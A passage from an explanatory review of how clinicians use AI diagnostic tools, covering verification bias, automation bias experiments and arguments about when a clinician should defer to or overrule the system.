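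These formulas assume that a check is either positive or negative. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this assumption makes doctors test too little, because many tests give a result on a scale and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. A bigger problem is that doctors rarely know the harms, benefits and probabilities precisely, as Mandell admits, and patients differ in how much risk they will accept. Rough numbers are often enough, though. In this example, the doctor should do the check if the patient's probability is 20%, and also if it is 50%.

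A check may also take time that another patient needs. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a hospital's proposed sepsis alerts, which would put patients on a watch list for one physician assistant, who can monitor only a limited number of patients per shift, including those already receiving treatment. When the list is full, checking one more doubtful alert means neglecting another patient, and the expected harm to that patient must be weighed against the benefit of the check.

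### The most likely diagnosis is the wrong thing to check

Asking whether a software diagnosis is right can mislead, as Humpherys and Jones (2026) show with a hypothetical example in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*. A patient comes to an emergency department with chest discomfort, and a model gives five possible causes. The middle column shows the chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for patients known to have each cause.

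| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk with this cause | Events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (reduced blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 55.7 |

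If the software reports only "reflux", the doctor may assume that the patient's risk is 0.1%. But the patient only probably has reflux. To find the risk, multiply each probability by the risk for that cause, which gives the last column of the table for 1,000 patients, and add up the results:

(0.5 + 0.2 + 27 + 8 + 20) / 1,000 ≈ 5.6%

That is more than fifty times 0.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the three serious causes, which together have a probability of 30%.

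A colleague could therefore review the case and correctly agree that reflux is the most likely cause without reducing the risk. A test that ruled out muscle pain would raise the risk to 6.8%, because the other causes would become more likely. A scan that ruled out both the embolism and the dissection would lower the risk to about 3.1%, and it would reach 0.1% only after another test ruled out the coronary syndrome.

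The calculation makes two main assumptions. The first is that the model's probabilities are right for patients with this information, and the second is that once the cause is known, the information doesn't help predict the outcome. The second assumption could easily fail. If this patient is young and otherwise healthy, an acute coronary syndrome might carry a risk of 5% instead of 15%, which would make the total 3.8%. Humpherys and Jones also assume that the patient has exactly one of the five causes and receives the usual care. Whether or not these assumptions hold, the figure of 0.1% would be right only if somebody had established that the patient had reflux.

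They also imagine an insurer that pays for a scan only if a serious cause is more likely than not. It would refuse to pay for this patient's scan, because the probability of a serious cause is 30%. But when one of the possible causes leads to death or cardiac arrest in half the people who have it, a scan can be worth its cost even if the probability of a serious cause is well below 50%.

An AI system can give dangerous advice before reaching a correct final diagnosis. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 96 cardiology admissions to AI systems one stage at a time. Among the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, often because the system left out something urgent. Across the study's three sources of cases, a detailed correction fixed 73.6% of first errors,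 but new potentially unsafe advice followed 30.2% of those corrections. A doctor who corrects such a system therefore needs to check what it recommends next.

### Why clinicians seldom learn which outputs were wrong

Doctors might learn when to check a system if they found out which of its outputs were wrong, but verification bias affects their own experience as well as published figures. A doctor who investigates only flagged patients may conclude that the system raises too many alarms and never misses anyone.

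Some misses are discovered later. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* explains that a missed breast cancer may appear between screenings or at the next one. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* cites studies in which about a third of newly diagnosed breast cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier mammograms. A careful reader might still not have found them at the time, because a tumour is easier to see when you know where it is.

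Treatment can also remove the evidence needed to check a prediction, as in the stoma example. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) discusses models that predict which patients will return to hospital, so that staff can telephone those at high risk. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, and the calls prevent half of the returns. Only 20 patients return instead of 40, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

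Sometimes the answer exists but never reaches the person who made the decision. An ambulance crew hands over a patient and leaves before the hospital makes a diagnosis. In a German survey, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 95% of ambulance staff who thought the hospital's diagnosis would help them said they wanted it so they could learn for future calls. *FPHC Wellbeing Charter*, which covers emergency care before hospital, attributes missing feedback to a lack of resources and concerns about sharing patients' information. It also says a coroner's findings may take a long time to arrive.

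*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

### Getting some of the answers back

A hospital can look for misses by reviewing a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for AI models that evaluate clinical text, with reviewers who do not know the model's output. They also recommend reviewing a random sample of cases in which the model and the clinician agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. But a sample may need to be large to find rare misses. If a hospital tested 100 of the 860 unflagged patients in the 1,000-patient example, it would have a 54% chance of finding none of the five who were ill.

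Using existing reports takes fewer resources. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a scheme in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the imaging software's outputs at several sites. Staff then inspect the discrepancies and enter the confirmed results. But the extracted diagnoses may be wrong, and if a radiologist accepted the software's error, the report will match the software's output, so nobody will inspect the case.

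*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem at first. A new model starts in "silent mode", where doctors don't see its outputs, so it can't influence their reports or treatment. Once the model goes live, the platform records the model's inputs, outputs and version, and how clinicians interacted with it. If the model's performance falls below a set standard, it goes back to silent mode for testing, and the hospital can return to an earlier version if the problem persists.

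Silent mode doesn't help when doctors would have treated the patients anyway. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens instead use randomized trials, in which the untreated group shows how often the predicted event happens without treatment. When a trial isn't possible, researchers can compare patients just above the treatment threshold with those just below it, who should be very similar. In simulations for *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), 3,000 patients were enough for stable results. This comparison shows whether using the model to choose patients for treatment helps those near the threshold, but not whether any one prediction was right.

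Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own diagnosis in every case before they see the model's. Reviewers could then sample some cases, establish the best available answer for each, and count how often the clinician, the model or both were wrong. A rise in shared errors would suggest that the model had become a worse check on its users, even if its accuracy had improved. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of this kind for unaided clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases.

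## How do clinicians decide whether to accept, check or reject a recommendation?

Asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the model's, as Amoei and colleagues propose, also lets researchers study how advice changes their decisions. Researchers can compare a clinician's first answer, the model's answer and her final answer. If they also have labels, they can count cases of automation bias, where a clinician follows an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, and of under-reliance, or AI aversion, where she rejects an output that is right.

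Experimenters can count these mistakes only because they have labels that the participants lack. They also tend to choose cases with clear labels, which may be easier than the cases that trouble doctors at work. Researchers who observe or interview clinicians usually have no labels. Their studies are closer to real practice, where nobody yet knows who is right, but without labels they can't show who made the better decision.

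### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer or determine bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

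Only the lung radiologists consistently used the tool's results in their final judgements. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the tool's results to their own knowledge and reconciling the two when they differed. This took a lot of effort, and the radiologists were already overworked. Radiologists in the other two departments either regularly ignored the tool or accepted its results without much reflection.

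Neither a radiologist who ignores a tool nor one who accepts everything from it has examined the output for this patient. The study can't show whether the extra effort led to more accurate diagnoses for the lung patients. Some outputs may also be easier to check than others. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a lung scan, but she has much less to examine if a tool returns only a number.

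Radiologists may not know how thoroughly they are expected to review AI findings. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Swedish breast radiologists were unclear about this, and several doubted that they had the competence to do the review.

### Advice that nobody could grade

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose a problem with no established right answer, the treatment of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to inflammation and failing organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

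The researchers rebuilt a well-known model called the AI Clinician using the records of 18,143 patients. It assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends whichever of 25 dose combinations it estimates will best prevent death in that state. Nobody had tested it prospectively in a clinic. The records can't show whether its advice is right, because they contain only the outcomes of the treatments patients received.

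Twenty-four intensive care clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians, then chose treatments for four past patients while thinking aloud. The researchers had picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from what clinicians most often did for similar patients. Each participant decided about the first patient without the AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in plain text, and for the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had most influenced the model's assessment of the patient. For the fourth, they saw a chart of five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often clinicians had used it.

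Participants rated the AI as more useful when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw plain text, but neither chart changed their decisions. They chose the model's full recommendation about 42% of the time whichever version they saw. They chose the same treatment 33% of the time without seeing the recommendation, a difference of about two decisions out of the 24 made with each version. Clinicians adopted a full recommendation that most of the senior physicians had not chosen on their own in only 6 of the 72 decisions made with the AI.

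The recordings showed more variety than these percentages:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took parts of a recommendation and rejected, changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

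Clinicians' confidence in their own first assessment seems to have mattered most. The seven who ignored the model were mostly sure of their plan before they considered its advice. One of the three in the "consider" group followed the model when ambivalent about one patient but flatly dismissed its dose for another. Negotiators also considered how sick the patient was, and were more willing to accept surprising advice if the patient seemed stable. One went along with vasopressors instead of fluids because "it's a coin toss anyway".

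Another negotiator agreed with giving a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. That is sensible when it's unclear whether the model or the clinician is right, because the patient's response provides new evidence. But accepting half of a recommendation can also produce a treatment that the model didn't recommend and the clinician wouldn't have chosen alone. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how such compromises affect patients.

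Eleven participants wanted to collect more information at the bedside. If the AI disagreed about fluids, one of them would raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. This is a good check by the standards of the last section because it uses information the model doesn't have.

Eight participants expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines and became suspicious when it didn't. "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI," one said after it recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure didn't seem low. Guidelines are a reasonable test of whether advice is absurd, but a model that never departed from them would add little, and Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that early vasopressors can help. The clinicians couldn't tell from the departure alone whether the model had found something useful or made an error.

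### What clinicians want to know first

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals. To trust a system, the interviewees wanted it to be validated locally and endorsed by their institution, with clear rules about who was accountable. They also worried about errors that software presents confidently. Some had only heard about such systems or used simpler ones, so they may respond differently to a real recommendation.

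Clinicians have good reason to demand local validation, because a system can be much less accurate at a new hospital. An institution's endorsement is weaker evidence unless the institution has done that validation.

*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 16 patients in Liège. One radiologist worried about confident errors: "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Software that abstained when uncertain would partly address this complaint, but it could still be confidently wrong. Participants also regarded an error by AI as less acceptable than the same sort of error by a physician. A doctor who applied that standard could reject software that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

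Experienced clinicians in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* described turning to AI for a second opinion on a possible melanoma when they were still unsure after their own assessment. They disagreed about whether this was like asking a greater expert, a peer or a less expert colleague. They can't tell which comparison is right from the published accuracy, because they consult the software only about the cases they find hardest, which may be hard for the software too.

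### 499 disagreements about the middle ear

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 eardrum images as showing a chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The images had labels to compare the answers with, so the researchers could count how often each participant was right. Three months later, the participants diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with a model's diagnosis but no confidence score or explanation. The model diagnosed 95 of the 100 images correctly.

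Altogether the readers made 1,300 diagnoses in each session. In 499 cases, the reader's first diagnosis differed from the model's.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| First diagnosis differed from AI | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
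| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 31.7% |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 155 | 181 | 384 |
| Right diagnoses lost | 15 | 11 | 20 | 46 |

Only 13 of the 46 lost diagnoses could have come from automation bias, where the reader follows the model. In the other 33, the reader's first diagnosis had matched the model's, and the reader then switched to a different one. Yi and colleagues think these readers saw the image differently three months later.

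The counts also imply that readers switched to the model's diagnosis in about 85% of the cases where they had been wrong and the model was right (379 of roughly 445), and kept their own diagnosis in about 70% of the cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

The test results aren't a good reason for clinicians to accept the model's diagnosis every time. Every group would have scored higher by doing so, since the model diagnosed 95% of the images correctly and the groups diagnosed 90.1% correctly even with its help. But to label both the training and test images, two otologists examined each one independently, and the researchers discarded any on which they disagreed. The test therefore omitted some of the hardest images, and it scored the model against the same kind of agreed labels used to train it.

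The improvement is also hard to attribute entirely to the AI. Every reader worked first without it and then with it, so some may have learned or remembered something in between. They looked at single still images, for a median of 3 seconds each in both sessions, whereas a doctor in a clinic can move the endoscope and ask the patient about hearing loss.

### When the advice is wrong

In the ear study, the model was wrong about only five images. Other researchers have planted errors to observe more responses to bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

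| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this gap comes from right suggestions helping readers, so it doesn't measure how much worse readers did with wrong suggestions than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests wrong advice can be worse than none. Right advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below its level without AI.

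Training in how language models fail doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

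Blinded reviewers gave an average score of 84.9% to physicians who saw unaltered recommendations and 73.3% to those whose recommendations included the errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The 73.3% includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice would have done better alone.

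Some of the decisions counted as mistakes in these experiments may have been reasonable given what the doctors knew. If software is usually right and a doctor has no evidence against its answer, following it can be a good policy even though she will sometimes be wrong as a result. However, Dratsch's radiologists had less reason to trust the software than they probably thought, because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get ten cases in a row right about 6% of the time.

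Total harm also depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. If readers misdiagnosed 80% of patients for whom the software was wrong, as Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists did, a system with a 30% error rate would lead to about 240 misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of lung pathology software in which the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. At that error rate, the same 80% would lead to about 18 misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients. But doctors who rarely see an error may become less watchful, so the 80% could rise as the error rate falls.

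*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify. This is worrying because it means doctors tend to rely on software most when they are least likely to catch its mistakes.

One study in ordinary clinics found no such deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot. That seems right, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored good advice, or if the chatbot mostly suggested what they would have done anyway.

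### Does experience protect a doctor?

More experienced radiologists did better in Dratsch's study, although even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a post on the company RT Medical's blog, describes a South Korean study with a similar result. Taehee Lee and colleagues asked ten readers to interpret chest images from 100 patients, first alone and then with a language model that was right about either 76% or 27% of the cases. Readers were less likely to accept a wrong answer if they had expertise in the type of image (an odds ratio of 0.54, where 1 would mean no difference), and somewhat less likely if they were more confident in their own hypothesis.

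The ear study fits this pattern less well. Professors were the most willing to reject the model, and they were right more often than junior residents when they did. But with the AI they were less accurate than senior residents, and after seeing its diagnosis they reported a chronic infection or fluid in some ears they had correctly judged to have neither. They changed 6% of their initially correct diagnoses to wrong ones, compared with 3% for senior residents and 7% for juniors. These differences may mean little, because the study had only three professors and most of these changes were probably unrelated to the AI.

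Seniority may also be a poor guide to whether a doctor will catch a wrong answer. To reject one for a good reason, she has to notice something in the image or the history that doesn't fit. A senior doctor working outside her specialty may be no better at this than a trainee, and her confidence could make her reject right answers as well.

### When the advice is right

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

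This result suggests that the physicians left a lot of good advice unused. They may not have rejected it, because they decided what to ask and may never have seen the answer the model gave on its own. Later trials were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than those without it, though they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone.

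Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake in the same people. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from a system called CORA, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

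Physicians who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when CORA was right, and those who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. They were therefore about as likely to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. Ear doctors adopted correct diagnoses more often (about 85%), perhaps because the model they used was right more often or because they were less invested in a first answer they had given three months earlier.

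Physicians can wrongly trust or distrust a recommendation when they judge only the output. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted a wrong output from a reasoning model in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37. They made both mistakes less often with an agentic system, which used tools whose steps they could inspect.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether more time would help. Interrogating the tool took effort in the lung department, and physicians with GPT-4 spent longer on patient care decisions, but neither study randomly assigned doctors different amounts of time. With more time, a doctor could find the software's mistake or talk herself out of a right answer. Whether the extra time is worthwhile also depends on what else she could do with it.

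### Reasons and citations

Showing clinicians the reasons for a recommendation may not help them tell good advice from bad. *AI Consilium* describes two relevant studies. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from systematically biased AI. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

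Chanda and colleagues' study suggests how reasons can both help and mislead physicians. Each physician first judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, even if they thought the answer was wrong, and then decided whether to change their own. The table shows how often they finished with the right answer.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
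| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two of three physicians thought a citation supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the other questions. But when a wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians abandoned 15 of 23 right answers. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who already found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, despite the instructions.

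Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with written explanations, according to RT Medical. Better-argued explanations made readers less likely to reject right answers (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71).

The format of an explanation may also affect clinicians' decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats for radiologists. According to a summary of the results in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

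That last finding casts some doubt on the idea that a list of plausible diagnoses will make doctors more careful, though a language model's list isn't a prediction set with a known coverage rate. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning also seems to conflict with the result from Jabbour and colleagues. This may be because a radiologist can compare written claims, such as where a lesion is, with the image, but has to guess how the software interpreted a highlighted area. Neither study settles whether this is the reason, and step-by-step reasoning could still mislead a doctor if every step sounds plausible.

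### Showing confidence and accuracy

A displayed confidence score can help only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers, and MedGemma's did not on its hardest questions. In Lee and colleagues' study, high model confidence was associated with better decisions about whether to accept the answer (odds ratio 3.82). The association was weaker among expert readers, perhaps because they had better evidence of their own.

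A system can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this approach reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, cases where the clinician misses a condition the patient has. A hospital that used it to prevent overreliance would therefore need to check whether doctors were missing more disease.

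*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the most direct test of showing doctors both an accuracy figure and a warning about the individual case. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green signal for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

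Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Since they saw the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The benchmark figure was the same for all six cases, so physicians couldn't have used it to identify the three with wrong advice. If it helped, it probably did so by making physicians more cautious in general, which could also lead them to reject good advice.

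The case ratings could point to particular errors, but the researchers had planted those errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they share with ChatGPT. If they missed a shared mistake, a physician would see a reassuring signal beside a wrong diagnosis.

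## Whose judgement should prevail when clinician and system disagree?

Suppose a physician thinks a patient has pneumonia, but the software reports clear lungs. If her only evidence about which answer is right is that the software is right more often than she is, she should follow it. Over 1,000 patients, software that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors, while a physician who is 85% accurate makes 150, so following her answer in every disagreement would lead to 50 more errors than following the software's.

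This is a good argument for deference, but the 90% doesn't describe the cases in which the two disagree. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and they make their errors independently:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| System wrong | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The clinician and the system disagree about 220 of the 1,000 patients (22%). The system is right about only 135 of these (61%), and the clinician is right about the other 85. When the two agree, they are right about 765 of 780 patients (98%), so most of the system's right answers are ones the clinician also gave.

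In practice, their errors probably overlap more than this, because some cases are hard for everyone. If both were wrong about 50 patients instead of 15, they would disagree about only 150, and the system would be right about 100 of those, or 67%. Shared errors strengthen the case for following the system when the two disagree. They also make agreement less reassuring, since about 6% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, rather than 2%.

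The 61% also averages two very different situations. Suppose 5% of patients are ill, and the clinician and the system are each as accurate for ill patients as for healthy ones. In about 88 of 1,000 cases, the system flags somebody the clinician considers healthy, and only 7 of these patients (8%) are ill. In about 132 cases, it clears somebody the clinician considers ill, and 128 of these patients (97%) are healthy. A clinician who knew only the 61% would follow the system in both situations and treat many healthy people.

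She still shouldn't ignore the flags. With the costs used earlier, an independent check is worthwhile once the chance of disease reaches about 7%, so an 8% chance would just justify one.

### Evidence the system never received

The clinician may also learn something that neither answer was based on. Suppose she thinks an X-ray shows a fracture and the software reports none, with the odds at 135 to 85 in the software's favour. She then examines the patient and finds a sore spot over the bone, a sign three times as common in patients with a fracture as in those without. The odds become 135 to 255, and the chance that the software is right falls from 61% to 35%. A finding only 1.6 times as common in patients with a fracture would have made the odds about even.

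But the finding has to be new. If she examined the patient before reading the X-ray, and the 85% describes her accuracy with that examination, the odds already account for the sore spot. Counting it again would make her too confident. This mistake is hard to avoid because doctors rarely know how accurate they are with or without a particular piece of evidence.

Knowledge about the system can also justify preferring the clinician's judgement. If the system is 70% accurate on images from an old machine, and the clinician is still 85% accurate, the system will be right in only 29% of their disagreements about those images.

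### Should the clinician defer?

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes two versions of the view that a clinician should defer to the system. Bjerring and Busch hold the stricter one. They argue that a clinician who meets her epistemic obligation to believe what the evidence best supports will bring her verdict into line with a superior system's. Her practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from doing so, but she has to justify the exception.

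Bjerring and Busch also see a drawback for patients. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, retells their example of an opaque system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects, but her doctor can't find out why it ranked this treatment above the others. The doctor can tell her that the system has a good record, but that doesn't help her much in deciding whether to have the operation.

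Grote and Berens are more guarded. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. She can't easily judge how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its result, but they think deferring would be reasonable because its developers probably trained and tested it on several experts' opinions. Drawing on several experts protects a patient from one doctor's odd habits, but not from mistakes the experts shared.

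Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs against doctors. Those who favour deferring to the system can accept this and limit their claim to systems that have done well in local tests. A harder objection to answer is that the doctor and the system have different evidence. A patient may describe symptoms in a way that fits none of the system's categories, and an experienced doctor may notice something she can't easily put into words.

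Doctors may give too much weight to what they notice. In the middle ear study, when readers rejected the model's diagnosis, they were right only 32% of the time. But those readers had a single still image and no patient to examine, so we can infer little from the study about doctors who have evidence of their own.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026) reject deference to the system on more general grounds in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. They argue that regulatory clearance, hospital adoption and published performance, even together, do not justify relying on an output for an individual patient. If they mean that these cannot guarantee the output is correct, they are right, but a good record still gives some support for relying on it, as it does for a blood test.

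Their point about the pattern of errors is more persuasive. A radiologist's misses come from her own fatigue and blind spots and are mostly scattered among her patients, whereas a model's misses tend to be concentrated in particular groups of patients, in every hospital that uses it. Doctors can also be wrong about whole groups, as with the US schizophrenia diagnoses. But if every clinician deferred to the same model, such a pattern might go unnoticed. Because the models Hanhart and Zohar discuss don't change after clearance, a clinician who overrules one corrects only that decision unless her hospital has a way to record and act on her objection.

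### The right to overrule

Many professional guidelines give the clinician the final say. Pozzi and colleagues quote the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the Montreal Declaration, which all call for a person to be able to override a system or make the final decision. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems. The clinician can talk to the patient and is accountable for the outcome.

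The view that the clinician's judgement should prevail is popular. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors argued physicians would keep their authority and remain responsible. *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports that 82.5% of 833 students said the physician's judgement should prevail when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment, while 8.4% would follow the algorithm. The students' answers are evidence of what future doctors will accept, but they don't show whether physicians or algorithms are more often right.

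The main weakness of the guidelines is that they don't specify when a clinician should overrule the system. If the clinician in the first example overruled it in all 220 disagreements, she would make 150 errors, the same number as she would make without it. Pozzi and colleagues also mention a 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people suffered serious injuries after a person overrode a computerized safety system. They couldn't point to a similar case in medicine, and they think researchers have neglected the harm done when doctors overrule correct outputs.

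Supporters of the clinician's right to overrule the system can reply that the right doesn't oblige her to use it, and that somebody has to be able to stop a faulty system. This is a sound defence of the right, but knowing that she may overrule the system doesn't help her judge whether this patient has pneumonia.

### Asking a second physician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement". If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge, she must ask another physician for a second opinion. If the system confirms her diagnosis, she needn't do anything more.

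Their argument starts from how two doctors settle a disagreement. Both have similar training and the same evidence, so each should take the other's view seriously and become less confident in her own. They then exchange reasons, and one may persuade the other or both may decide they need another test. A system can't take part in this exchange, because it neither gives reasons of the right kind nor responds to the doctor's. Yet the doctor can't simply dismiss its output, so she has to justify her diagnosis against it without such an exchange.

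Kempt and Nagel compare a system that disagrees with a physician to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the physician can discuss it with him. They say the physician shouldn't adopt the colleague's diagnosis based on his record, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

One objection is that a system's accuracy might be reason enough to follow it. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and society has rules for compensating people whom the drugs harm. Kempt and Nagel reply that if accuracy alone settles the matter, the disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". They are right, but a patient may care more about the right diagnosis than about how her doctors reached it.

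The rule may in fact serve her well on that count. Suppose the second physician is also 85% accurate and her answer decides the 220 disputed cases:

| Who prevails in a disagreement | Errors per 1,000 patients | Second opinions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 150 | 0 |
| The system | 100 | 0 |
| A second physician with independent errors | 48 | 220 |
| A second physician who repeats the first one's answer half the time | 99 | 220 |

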